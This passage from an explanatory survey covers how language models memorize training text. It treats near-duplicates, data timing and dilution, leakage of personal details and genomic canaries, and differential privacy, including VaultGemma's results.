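For 10-token endings, the rate for unseen text was about 24% of the rate for training text. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization. For 50-token endings, guessing explains almost none of the matches. The 0.04% rate for unseen text comes from a single match, plus one that the method adds as a safety margin, and the matching passage turned out to contain text from the training data.

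Longer endings therefore give stronger evidence, although models reproduce fewer of them. With the false-positive rate set at about 0.1%, the share of training passages above the threshold exceeded that rate by 2.64 percentage points for 50-token endings and 1.06 points for 10-token endings. Some short endings are so easy to guess that the threshold has to be very high. In the researchers' example, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009.

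Cooper and colleagues also checked a method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. Its developers had treated success as a sign of memorization. The method worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But it also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

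*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* raises the separate concern that a model may complete a text word for word even if its training data contained no exact match. Some researchers conclude that extraction is poor evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues disagree, partly because the supposedly unseen texts may have had near-duplicates in the training data. They also argue that a matched comparison still shows whether the model completes training text better than similar text it was not trained on.

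### How much of a book a model memorizes

Cooper and colleagues then applied matched comparisons to whole books. They paired each of four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer book by the same author that the model couldn't have seen. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The newer book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model probably had seen, so the researchers removed such quotations before comparing the books.

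They moved a 100-token window through each book, using the first half as the prompt and the second half as the ending. The threshold was the highest probability of any ending in the newer book. The table shows the share of each older book's text that was part of at least one ending above the threshold, and the share at a threshold 100,000 times higher.

| Book | Memorized | Memorized with the higher threshold |
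|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | almost none | not reported |

Most of the memorized text is far above the threshold, so a somewhat imperfect match between the paired books would not change the results much. The comparison doesn't explain why the books differ. Passages from a bestseller may appear on many websites, so a book that occurs once in a collection of books can have many more copies elsewhere in the training data.

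Much less of the text is extractable in practice. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 12.3% of the text was in endings that had at least a 95% chance of being generated word for word within 100,000 attempts. More than half of the book was therefore memorized but could not be reliably extracted this way.

Counting only exact copies can understate what a model reproduces, but checking every variant would take far too much computation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut. As the model generates an ending, a program keeps the 20 most probable partial versions at each token and drops the rest. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished versions that are within five token edits of the original. The result is a minimum, because the program may have dropped other close versions. Measured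 this way, the extractable share was at least 18.7%.

The researchers counted a passage as extractable if this total was at least 0.1% per attempt. On Wikipedia text from OLMo 2 32B's training data, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. The standard test, which uses greedy decoding and exact matching, found 0.61%. The share stayed near zero on held-out Wikipedia text, so the increase was not simply due to lucky guesses.

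The difference was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 2 70B could produce 1,606 of the book's passages only in slightly altered form, compared with 76 for Llama 2 7B. In one case, an exact-match test would have missed a version the model had a 77.7% probability of producing, because it had an extra space after a dash.

### How much a near-duplicate counts

Small differences between copies in the training data also matter. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied copyright traps, artificial sequences that writers hide in their work to test later whether a model trained on it. The researchers generated 100 traps of 100 tokens each and inserted each into a different public-domain book. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the books for one pass and ran a membership inference attack on the traps.

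| Versions of the trap in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

Nine near-duplicates with four replaced tokens raised the AUC almost as much as nine exact copies did. If only exact copies mattered, the AUC in the last two rows would have been 0.59.

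*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, expressed the effect of a near-duplicate as a fraction of an exact copy's. The researchers first measured how well an attack detected a canary with different numbers of exact copies. They then replaced the extra copies with near-duplicates, found how many exact copies would have given the same result, and calculated each near-duplicate's contribution.

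In four small models from different developers, a near-duplicate counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy when 10% of its tokens were replaced, and as 0.13 to 0.19 when half were replaced. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens reduced the value only to 0.83. Changing the word order had a larger effect. When the researchers rearranged pieces of the canary so that 10% of its token pairs were in reverse order, the value fell to 0.53. Near-duplicates had similar effects when the researchers tested whether the model would generate an approximate copy of the canary instead of whether an attack could detect the canary.

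Overlap in wording mattered more than overlap in meaning. When the researchers replaced 10 of the 100 tokens with plausible alternatives, a near-duplicate counted as 0.65 of a copy, compared with 0.54 when the replacements were random. Paraphrases written by other language models counted as only 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy, and the highest-scoring ones shared the most word sequences with the original. The result may not hold for large models, since the researchers tested only small ones and added the canaries after the models' original training.

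Near-duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the collection for near-duplicates and scaled up the results. On average, each sequence had another 3,000 versions with up to about 10% of the tokens changed, and more than 20,000 with up to about half changed. One source of near-duplicates was a series of Wikipedia articles about French towns that differed mainly in the town's name and a few facts.

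The 3,000 closest versions could matter more than the exact copies. If each counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, together they have the same effect as at least 1,800 additional copies. The researchers estimated that the usual removal of repeated 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates with up to 20 edits for each sequence. But they chose heavily copied sequences and don't expect a random sequence to have many near-duplicates.

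These results complicate earlier studies that counted exact copies in the Pile. In 2024, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile also had at least one near-duplicate with at most four tokens replaced. About 10% had at least as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Some of the recall that researchers attributed to a given number of exact copies must therefore have come from near-duplicates. A sequence with two exact copies may also be much more common than it seems.

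Prashanth and colleagues' data don't fit this neatly. Among sequences with few exact copies, those with more near-duplicates were no more likely to be reproduced, and sometimes less likely. This may be because near-duplicates strengthen the tokens they share but compete where they differ. If 100 copies of a verse have "shall" and two have "will", a model will probably write "shall". It then fails an exact-match test on the rarer version, even though it has memorized the rest of the verse. This would also help explain why near-duplicates clearly increased memorization in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, which didn't require an exact match.

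### Corpus size and timing in Hubble

In the Hubble study, Wei and colleagues controlled for differences in content by randomly assigning each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Smaller sets of passages used only some of these numbers. The researchers started with a deduplicated web collection, removed 7,540 documents that matched any passage they planned to insert, and then placed each copy between two ordinary documents.

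The main experiment used eight models, one for every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the inserted passages. The insertions totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. Models trained with them performed as well on general tests as those trained without them.

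In the 8-billion-parameter models, the same number of copies led to less memorization in the larger collection on nearly all the tests, which covered book passages, biographies, chats and exam questions. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger collection. Because the experiment used only two collection sizes, it can't show whether 80 copies in 500 billion tokens have the same effect as 16 copies in 100 billion. Larger models also needed fewer copies to memorize a passage, so a developer who increases the model size along with the amount of data may lose some of the benefit of dilution.

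To study timing, the researchers trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the passages during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training. Sensitive text is therefore safer near the beginning of training, but developers can move only the text they have already identified as sensitive.

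An earlier study of Pythia, which Prashanth and colleagues cite, found that a sequence's position in training had no effect on whether the model memorized it. Hubble is a stronger test of timing because it concentrated every copy in one period. In ordinary training data, a heavily copied sequence is likely to appear again later, wherever its first copy appears.

The number of copies needed to produce a measurable effect also depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was measurably lower at 4 copies, but exact reproduction increased measurably only at 16. On some exam questions, a single copy raised the accuracy of models trained on the smaller collection.

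Membership inference was close to chance for examples that appeared once in the training data and almost perfect for those that appeared 64 times. The table gives the AUC of an attack that uses only the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from unpopular books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
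| Biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

None of the four simple attacks the researchers tried scored above 0.58 for single copies. A stronger attack, such as LiRA, might do better.

Wei and colleagues found that a book's popularity made little difference to memorization once they controlled the number of inserted copies. They had expected models to memorize popular books better, because other web pages are more likely to discuss them. They compared passages from frequently and rarely downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a library of free ebooks. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized popular books only slightly better. Related discussion therefore seems to matter much less than copies of the text itself, as Shilov and colleagues' results for paraphrases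 also suggest.

### Biographies and the attacker's knowledge

Many of Hubble's inserted biographies described invented people. Each had nine details, such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long random identifier. The researchers gave a model part of a biography and tested whether it could supply a missing detail or pick it from a list. In the hardest version, they gave it only the person's name.

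If the attacker knew the rest of the biography, accuracy was close to 100% at only 16 copies in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy was much lower if the attacker knew only the name, so here too a longer matching prompt made stored text easier to retrieve. Accuracy also varied between types of detail, so a model could reveal one fact from a biography but not another.

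Paraphrases had a different effect here than in the canary experiments. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. When each biography had many versions, attacks that used only the person's name were more successful on this model than on the one trained on exact copies. Paraphrases may do little to help a model memorize a particular wording, but they can help it answer questions about the facts. Deleting exact copies would leave these facts in the data.

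The researchers also inserted chats in which people with randomly assigned usernames revealed something about themselves. When a chat appeared 64 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could use a description of the person to pick the right username from ten candidates up to 34% of the time. Given the username instead, it did barely better than chance at picking the right description. One question may therefore extract information that another does not.

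### Forgetting during training

The timing experiment shows that models can forget memorized text. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Pythia. They compared 32 recited sequences and 32 recollected ones with two groups of 32 that the final model couldn't reproduce. Sequences in one of these groups had up to five copies each, and those in the other had more.

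Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. For any sequence, there is also a direction that would reduce the model's loss on it fastest. The study measured how closely the two agree using the cosine of the angle between them, which the researchers call alignment. A positive value means that the step improves the model's predictions of the sequence, and a negative value means that it makes them worse. The effect on the loss also depends on the size of the step and on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the parameters:

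change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of step) × (alignment)

If the sensitivity is 2 and the step size is 0.01, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.006, while an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.002. If a sequence's loss falls by 0.006 each time it appears, three steps of the second kind on other data would cancel one such reduction.

The researchers inserted the sequences into training batches at saved stages of training and calculated the resulting steps. These results are for the 1-billion-parameter model.

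| Sequences | Alignment with training on the sequence itself | Alignment with training on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | increasingly negative |
| Recollected | about 0.25 | about 0 |
| Not reproduced | about 0.18 | about 0 |

Recited sequences gained the most from each appearance, but training on other data kept undoing the gain. Eichin and colleagues say this is why these sequences needed many copies. Other data had little effect on recollected sequences, so a few copies were enough.

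This doesn't mean that models generally retain text with few copies. The researchers chose the recollected sequences from those the final model could still reproduce, which excluded any it had forgotten. They also sorted the sequences by number of exact copies, so some of the recollected ones may have had near-duplicates that reinforced them during training. Hubble avoided the first problem by inserting random passages. Its models' memorization of even heavily copied passages faded if no copies appeared after the first quarter of training.

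An exact-match test can also give different results for a borderline sequence even when the model and the prompt are the same. In the study, researchers couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized by the same models. Only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

### The text around a prompt

People rarely give a chatbot only the opening of a training passage, and many systems add documents from a search to help the model answer. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra text prevents extraction. They took 50,000 random passages of web text from the Pile and computed the probability that each of three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters would generate the passage's next 32 tokens. Each model received the opening of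 the passage alone, after a closely related document, or after an unrelated one.

The researchers counted an ending as exposed if its probability was above about 1 in 9 million, or an average of 61% per token. They chose a low threshold to include borderline endings, which an added document was most likely to affect. An attacker would need up to about 6 million attempts for an even chance of obtaining an exposed ending, which the researchers consider realistic for an automated attack. They didn't set the threshold by comparison with unseen text, so some of the exposed endings may simply have been predictable.

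Most of the exposed endings remained exposed no matter which document came first. Those that changed were mostly close to the threshold. Adding a document moved more endings below the threshold than above it, so the total number exposed fell. But some endings became exposed only when a document was present, and a test that uses only the opening of each passage would miss them.

The length of the opening mattered more. In Llama 3 8B, 318 of the 50,000 endings were exposed in at least one of the three situations when the opening had 32 tokens, and 858 were exposed when it had 128. The added document also mattered less with longer openings. Measured memorization fell substantially when the prompt included the special formatting that marks a user's message and the chatbot's reply. The model then has to give the ending as a reply instead of continuing the text, so the lower figure doesn't show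 that it has stored less.

### What a data curator could predict before training

Someone who prepares training data has to decide what to remove before the model exists. They can count exact copies and near-duplicates, look for simple patterns and rare tokens, and consider the sizes of the collection and the planned model, but they can't use the model's loss, which is one of the best predictors of memorization.

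A count of exact copies is most useful for heavily copied text. In Hubble, a simple attack could recognise almost any text inserted 64 times, even in the larger collection. A curator would need to include near-duplicates in the count and adjust it for the size of the collection. Simple patterns are also easy to find, and a model will often complete them whether or not they were in its training data.

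For text with few copies, predictions are much less reliable. Prashanth and colleagues' statistical model did better with separate predictions for the three categories than with a single prediction for all text. But its precision was low for sequences with few copies and no simple pattern, so many of those it flagged as memorized were not. The model also used Pythia's perplexity, so a prediction based only on the training data would have even less information.

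Eichin and colleagues could predict memorization early in training, but not before training began. After 10,000 steps, they could correctly classify 84.4% of the sequences as memorized or not from the 1-billion-parameter model's loss alone. Adding sensitivity, alignment and the size of the steps raised this to 90.6%. The sample contained only 128 sequences, chosen so that the final model could reproduce half of them.

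Real collections contain a much smaller share of memorized text, so a far larger share of warnings are false alarms. Suppose a model will memorize 1% of a million passages, and predictions are right 90% of the time for both memorized and other passages. They would correctly flag 9,000 passages and wrongly flag 99,000, so about 11 out of 12 warnings would be false. They would also miss 1,000 of the memorized passages.

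A developer could train a smaller model first and use it to estimate what a larger one will memorize. But in Pythia, recollected text grew faster with model size than any other category of memorized text, so a small model would probably miss many of the passages with few copies. Waiting until after training to remove memorized text is also risky. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of making a Hubble model forget selected passages and biographies. All three damaged its memory of similar text it was supposed to keep, and none achieved the intended result. If a curator already knows that a passage is sensitive, removing it and its near-duplicates before training is safer than relying on a prediction that the model won't memorize it.

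## 2023 to 2026: Personal information that appears only a few times

The evidence from large training collections is fairly reassuring for someone whose phone number appears on a single web page. In Hubble, simple attacks could barely recognize a biography that occurred once in the training data. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on a smaller, specialized collection. Such collections often contain more personal information, and the model may train on them several times.

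Chatbots can also reveal training data, because training a model to be a helpful assistant doesn't erase what it memorized earlier. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered gigabytes of training data from publicly available models. Under attack, ChatGPT produced training data 150 times as often as in normal use. The version published in 2025, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues), reports thousands of recovered examples. These totals cover training data of every kind, so they don't measure the risk to someone whose information appears only once.

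### Names in court cases, emails and reviews

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, the Enron emails and online reviews of healthcare providers. They had each model generate about 4 million tokens without a prompt. They then used software that recognizes names and other identifiers to search the output for personal details from the fine-tuning data, excluding any that a public model also produced.

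The 774-million-parameter model revealed 23% of the personal details in the court cases, 14% of those in the reviews and 7% of those in the emails. The smallest model revealed 9% of those in the court cases. Only about 30% of the personal details the larger model produced for the court cases came from its training data, so an attacker would also have to sort real details from invented ones.

Details with twice as many copies in the training data leaked about twice as often. Kandpal and colleagues had found a much steeper increase, in which models output a passage with ten copies about a thousand times as often as a passage with one. Lukas and colleagues note that the earlier study trained models from scratch and counted passages of any kind, but they don't establish which difference explains the gap. If leakage is proportional to copies, details with one copy leak a tenth as often as details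 with ten, not a thousandth as often. Some details that occurred only once did leak.

An attacker who already knew part of a record did much better. Given a sentence from a court case with a name blanked out, the best attack on the larger model recovered the name 18% of the time. With a list of 100 candidates that included the right name, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess.

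### How other people's data changes the risk

A person's exposure also depends on whose data is in the training set with theirs. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages and looked for the addresses in its output.

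Some addresses couldn't be extracted soon after the model trained on them but could be extracted later. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments. To find the cause, they removed later training text that contained the names in the affected addresses and repeated that part of the training. Afterward, all but 10 of 177 such addresses were no longer extractable.

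Each address was therefore rare, but few were singletons in Feldman's sense. Thousands of addresses can share a first name, a company domain or a format, and those shared pieces seem to work much like near-duplicates. This may also explain why the researchers could extract 57 addresses from a model fine-tuned on half of the pool but 283 from one fine-tuned on all of it. Part of that increase came from addresses that both models had trained on. In the most extreme case, adding more addresses raised extraction of the existing ones about 7.5 times.

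When Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the model again, the same prompts produced new ones. The prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds. This onion effect was already known from image classifiers. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. Retraining without any removal revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

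The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity under the first model. These tests used greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation per prompt, so a strongly memorized address may have kept the next most likely one from appearing.

### Secrets in fine-tuning data

OpenAI researchers studied fine-tuning in a more controlled setting in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, published in October 2026. They added invented customers with random four-digit codes to a set of banking queries and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, on the queries. Each training example had an input and a target response, and the model learned to predict only the response, which always contained the code.

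Memorization depended heavily on whether the input also contained the code. When it did, the model learned to copy the code and barely memorized it. Median exposure, the canary score based on the code's rank among all 10,000 possibilities, stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the researchers blanked out the code in the input, the model had to memorize it, and median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. Counting how often a detail appears can therefore overstate the risk if the model only has to copy that detail from its input, such as a phone number in an email that it learns to rewrite.

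Timing also mattered, but its effect depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The table shows median exposure for codes that appeared eight times, all within a single fifth of training.

| When the codes appeared | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that declines during training |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
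| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The most recent codes were the most exposed when the learning rate was constant, presumably because little training followed to overwrite them. When the rate declined, the last steps were so small that the model retained little from them. Hubble's results suggested placing sensitive text early in training, but this experiment shows that early placement can be the worse choice under some learning-rate schedules.

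The study also supports the finding that one person's data can expose another's. In a model that handles pictures and text, codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.11, which puts them in about the top 1/17 of candidates. When the researchers added other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times, the median for the same single-copy codes rose to 6.99, or about the top 1/127. All the secrets were artificial, and the researchers make no claim about how often real ones would leak.

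### Genomes and other distinctive records

In some collections, such as genomic datasets, nearly every record is distinctive. A few hundred genetic variants are enough to identify most people, and people can't change a leaked genome the way they can change a password. Their relatives share parts of that genome and may never have agreed to its use.

Genomic language models train on DNA sequences, which are made up of four nucleotides instead of words. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on only 1,000 sequences of 256 nucleotides. They added 100 random canaries of 64 nucleotides, each appearing 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. To test extraction, they gave the model the beginning of a canary and searched for the most probable continuations.

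On three datasets of real DNA, the search recovered every canary from the largest model, Evo (7 billion parameters), including those with a single copy in the training data. In a small model built for comparison, the recovery rate rose from about 10% with one copy to between 88% and 100% with 20 copies. The rate for a third model, DNABERT-2, stayed between 12% and 15% regardless of the number of copies. Memorization should increase with copies, so some of the DNABERT-2 recoveries may have been lucky guesses.

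DNABERT-2 had nevertheless stored information about the canaries. On one dataset, its perplexity was 1.74 on the canaries and 2.69 on new random sequences of the same kind. As with web text, a model can recognise a sequence that it rarely reproduces.

When the rest of Evo's training data was random DNA, the canaries looked like everything else, and the search recovered about 63% of those with one copy. Among real sequences, where random canaries are atypical, it recovered all of them. Atypicality could explain this difference, but Nemecek and colleagues offer another explanation, that biological structure in the surrounding data helps extraction. The evidence for either explanation is weak because the other models showed no such difference and Evo's results on random DNA varied a lot between runs.

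The experiment shows that a large model fine-tuned on a small collection can memorize a sequence that appears only once. It used no patient data, and the canaries were not real genes, so it does not establish that such a model would reveal a particular patient's genome. Small collections of medical scans may carry a similar risk, since diffusion models trained on few images soon start copying them.

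### Removing copies and masking names

Deduplication does not protect a person whose details occur once, because there is no second copy to remove. It may also miss a phone number that occurs in five documents with nothing else in common, because standard methods look for longer matches.

Masking, also called scrubbing, is a more direct defence. Before training, software tags names, addresses and other identifiers and replaces each one with a placeholder. This can protect a singleton completely only if the software finds every identifier. On clinical records, one modern tagger found 97% of names but only 80% of the numbers that identify care units. With 10,000 names, a 97% detection rate would leave 300 in the data.

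After Lukas and colleagues masked personal details in the court cases, their extraction rate fell from 23% to 0%. The 0% is too optimistic, because they used the same software to mask the details and to look for leaks. The software would probably miss any name in the model's output that it had missed during masking.

Masking also leaves the rest of the record in place. A membership inference attack still had an AUC of 0.82 on the masked data, compared with 0.96 on the original. Unmasked facts can identify someone when combined. Gender, birth date and postal code together single out 63% to 87% of the US population. Some sentences are private without containing any identifier. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, give the example of a question about someone's upcoming surgery.

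### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to decide which details are sensitive. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one record, M is the training procedure, and O is any set of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice:

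Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The guarantee works in both directions, so adding a record can't raise or lower the probability of any outcome by much. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ allows a small departure from the rule and is usually tiny, so the examples below ignore it.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of training data:

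1. Compute the change to the parameters that each record would cause by itself.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no record has more than a limited effect. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped changes and add random noise.
4. Update the model with the noisy result.

If each record can shift the parameters by at most 1 unit and the noise is typically about 10 units, the noise hides any single record's effect. A thousand records that shift the parameters in the same direction can move them by up to 1,000 units, so the model still learns what those records have in common.

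With ε = 2, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without a certain record has a one-in-a-million chance of printing the six-digit code in that record, training on the record can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

The protection weakens quickly if the same code occurs in several records. Removing five copies takes five steps, each of which can change the probability by a factor of e². The combined factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the chance of printing the code could be as high as 2.2%. Actual leakage may be far below this upper limit. In general, *k* copies multiply ε by *k*.

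When Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned with differential privacy (ε = 8), extraction from the court cases fell from 23% to about 3%. As expected, the details that still leaked all occurred more than once. If five colleagues discuss one woman's illness in separate emails, the privacy guarantee protects her less than it protects each email. A developer could set a stricter limit for groups of related records, but often wouldn't know which records belong together.

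### A language model with differential privacy throughout

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They used batches of about 518,000 sequences to keep the added noise small relative to what the model was learning.

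The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the training data, for which the group rule gives ε = 14, a factor of about 1.2 million. A person named in many different documents has even less formal protection. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model's announcement, explains that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

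The developers tested the model on about a million training passages, using 50-token prompts, and found no memorization, even when they counted outputs that differed slightly from the original text. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization. Training with differential privacy made the model considerably less capable, as the scores below show.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
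|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that the model is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The largest loss was on TriviaQA, which depends most on knowing particular facts, while the score for social situations hardly changed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Gemma 3 also used a newer design and training method.

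Fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy takes less computation, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorized earlier remains. Google has continued to develop this approach. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a way for companies to fine-tune models on their own data. To reduce the computation further, Yu and colleagues propose giving ordinary words less weight during private fine-tuning, so that more of each record's limited effect on the model goes to the sensitive ones. They report similar protection for canaries with about 90% less training time, but their method again needs software to find the sensitive words.

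### Why rare facts and small groups bear most of the cost

Differential privacy makes a model behave almost the same with or without any one record, so the model can't learn much that appears only in that record. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes and varied how often each fact occurred per pass. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and with ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts.

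These thresholds come from a small experiment with five facts at each frequency, and they don't apply to large collections. VaultGemma learned many facts with ε = 2 because its much larger batches let far more evidence accumulate relative to the noise.

Private models also make false claims about facts they failed to learn, rather than simply leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that were correct. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on articles about recent AI systems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning with ε = 8 gave no measurable benefit, with a score of 31.6%. Another language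 model did the scoring, but human reviewers also found more errors from a private model.

The noise added for differential privacy seems to spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. This fits the theory that a base model will make errors about facts missing from its training data, because differential privacy has nearly the same effect on facts that appear only a few times as leaving them out.

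The same reasoning applies to groups of people. Under Feldman's τ₁ bound, failing to fit a singleton adds to the error on its subpopulation, and differential privacy limits how well a model can fit one. Suppose a classifier with no examples from a subpopulation guesses among ten labels and is right 10% of the time. With ε = 1, one training example can raise its accuracy on that example to at most 27% (0.10 × e). The limit is 74% with two examples and about 96% with three, where the last figure comes from applying the rule to the probability of a wrong answer. Differential privacy hardly affects a group with thousands of examples.

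A hospital's data might include thousands of patients with a common illness and one with a very rare disease. A private model can learn about the common illness without depending on any one patient's record. But it could learn about the rare disease only from the one record it has to protect, so the model works worst for the patients who are most likely to be identifiable.

Records from other patients with the rare disease would reduce this conflict, but extra copies of the one patient's record would help the model only by weakening that patient's privacy guarantee.

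## 2023 to 2026: Hazardous material that appears only a few times

A model that has learned one step of a hazardous process can describe that step in new words, so a test for verbatim extraction can't show that the model is safe. A more useful measure is how many documents a model must be trained on before it can answer questions about their content.

Models usually need many documents to learn an ordinary fact, and removing most of the text on a subject makes a model much worse at that subject. But the experiments used trivia, invented biographies, medical text and harmless stand-ins for hazardous biology, so applying their results to a few dangerous documents is an inference, and it is weakest for large models.

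### How many documents it takes to learn a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of factual questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when they had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when they had about 10,000.

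The researchers read 300 of the relevant documents and found that only a third had enough information to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder. The researchers then chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 when a question originally had many relevant documents. When a question had few, the two models did about equally badly, so some of the correct answers to such questions may come from guessing or related text rather than from the few relevant documents.

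Larger models recalled more rare facts. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate comes from one 2022 model family, so it isn't a reliable limit for models with newer designs and training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also found that recall of scholarly references across 16 models improved with model size and with the number of publications on a topic. That study is correlational, and it used publication counts because the models' training data wasn't available.

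### Forgetting between appearances

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through training. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, after adding 120 invented passages to the data. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances.

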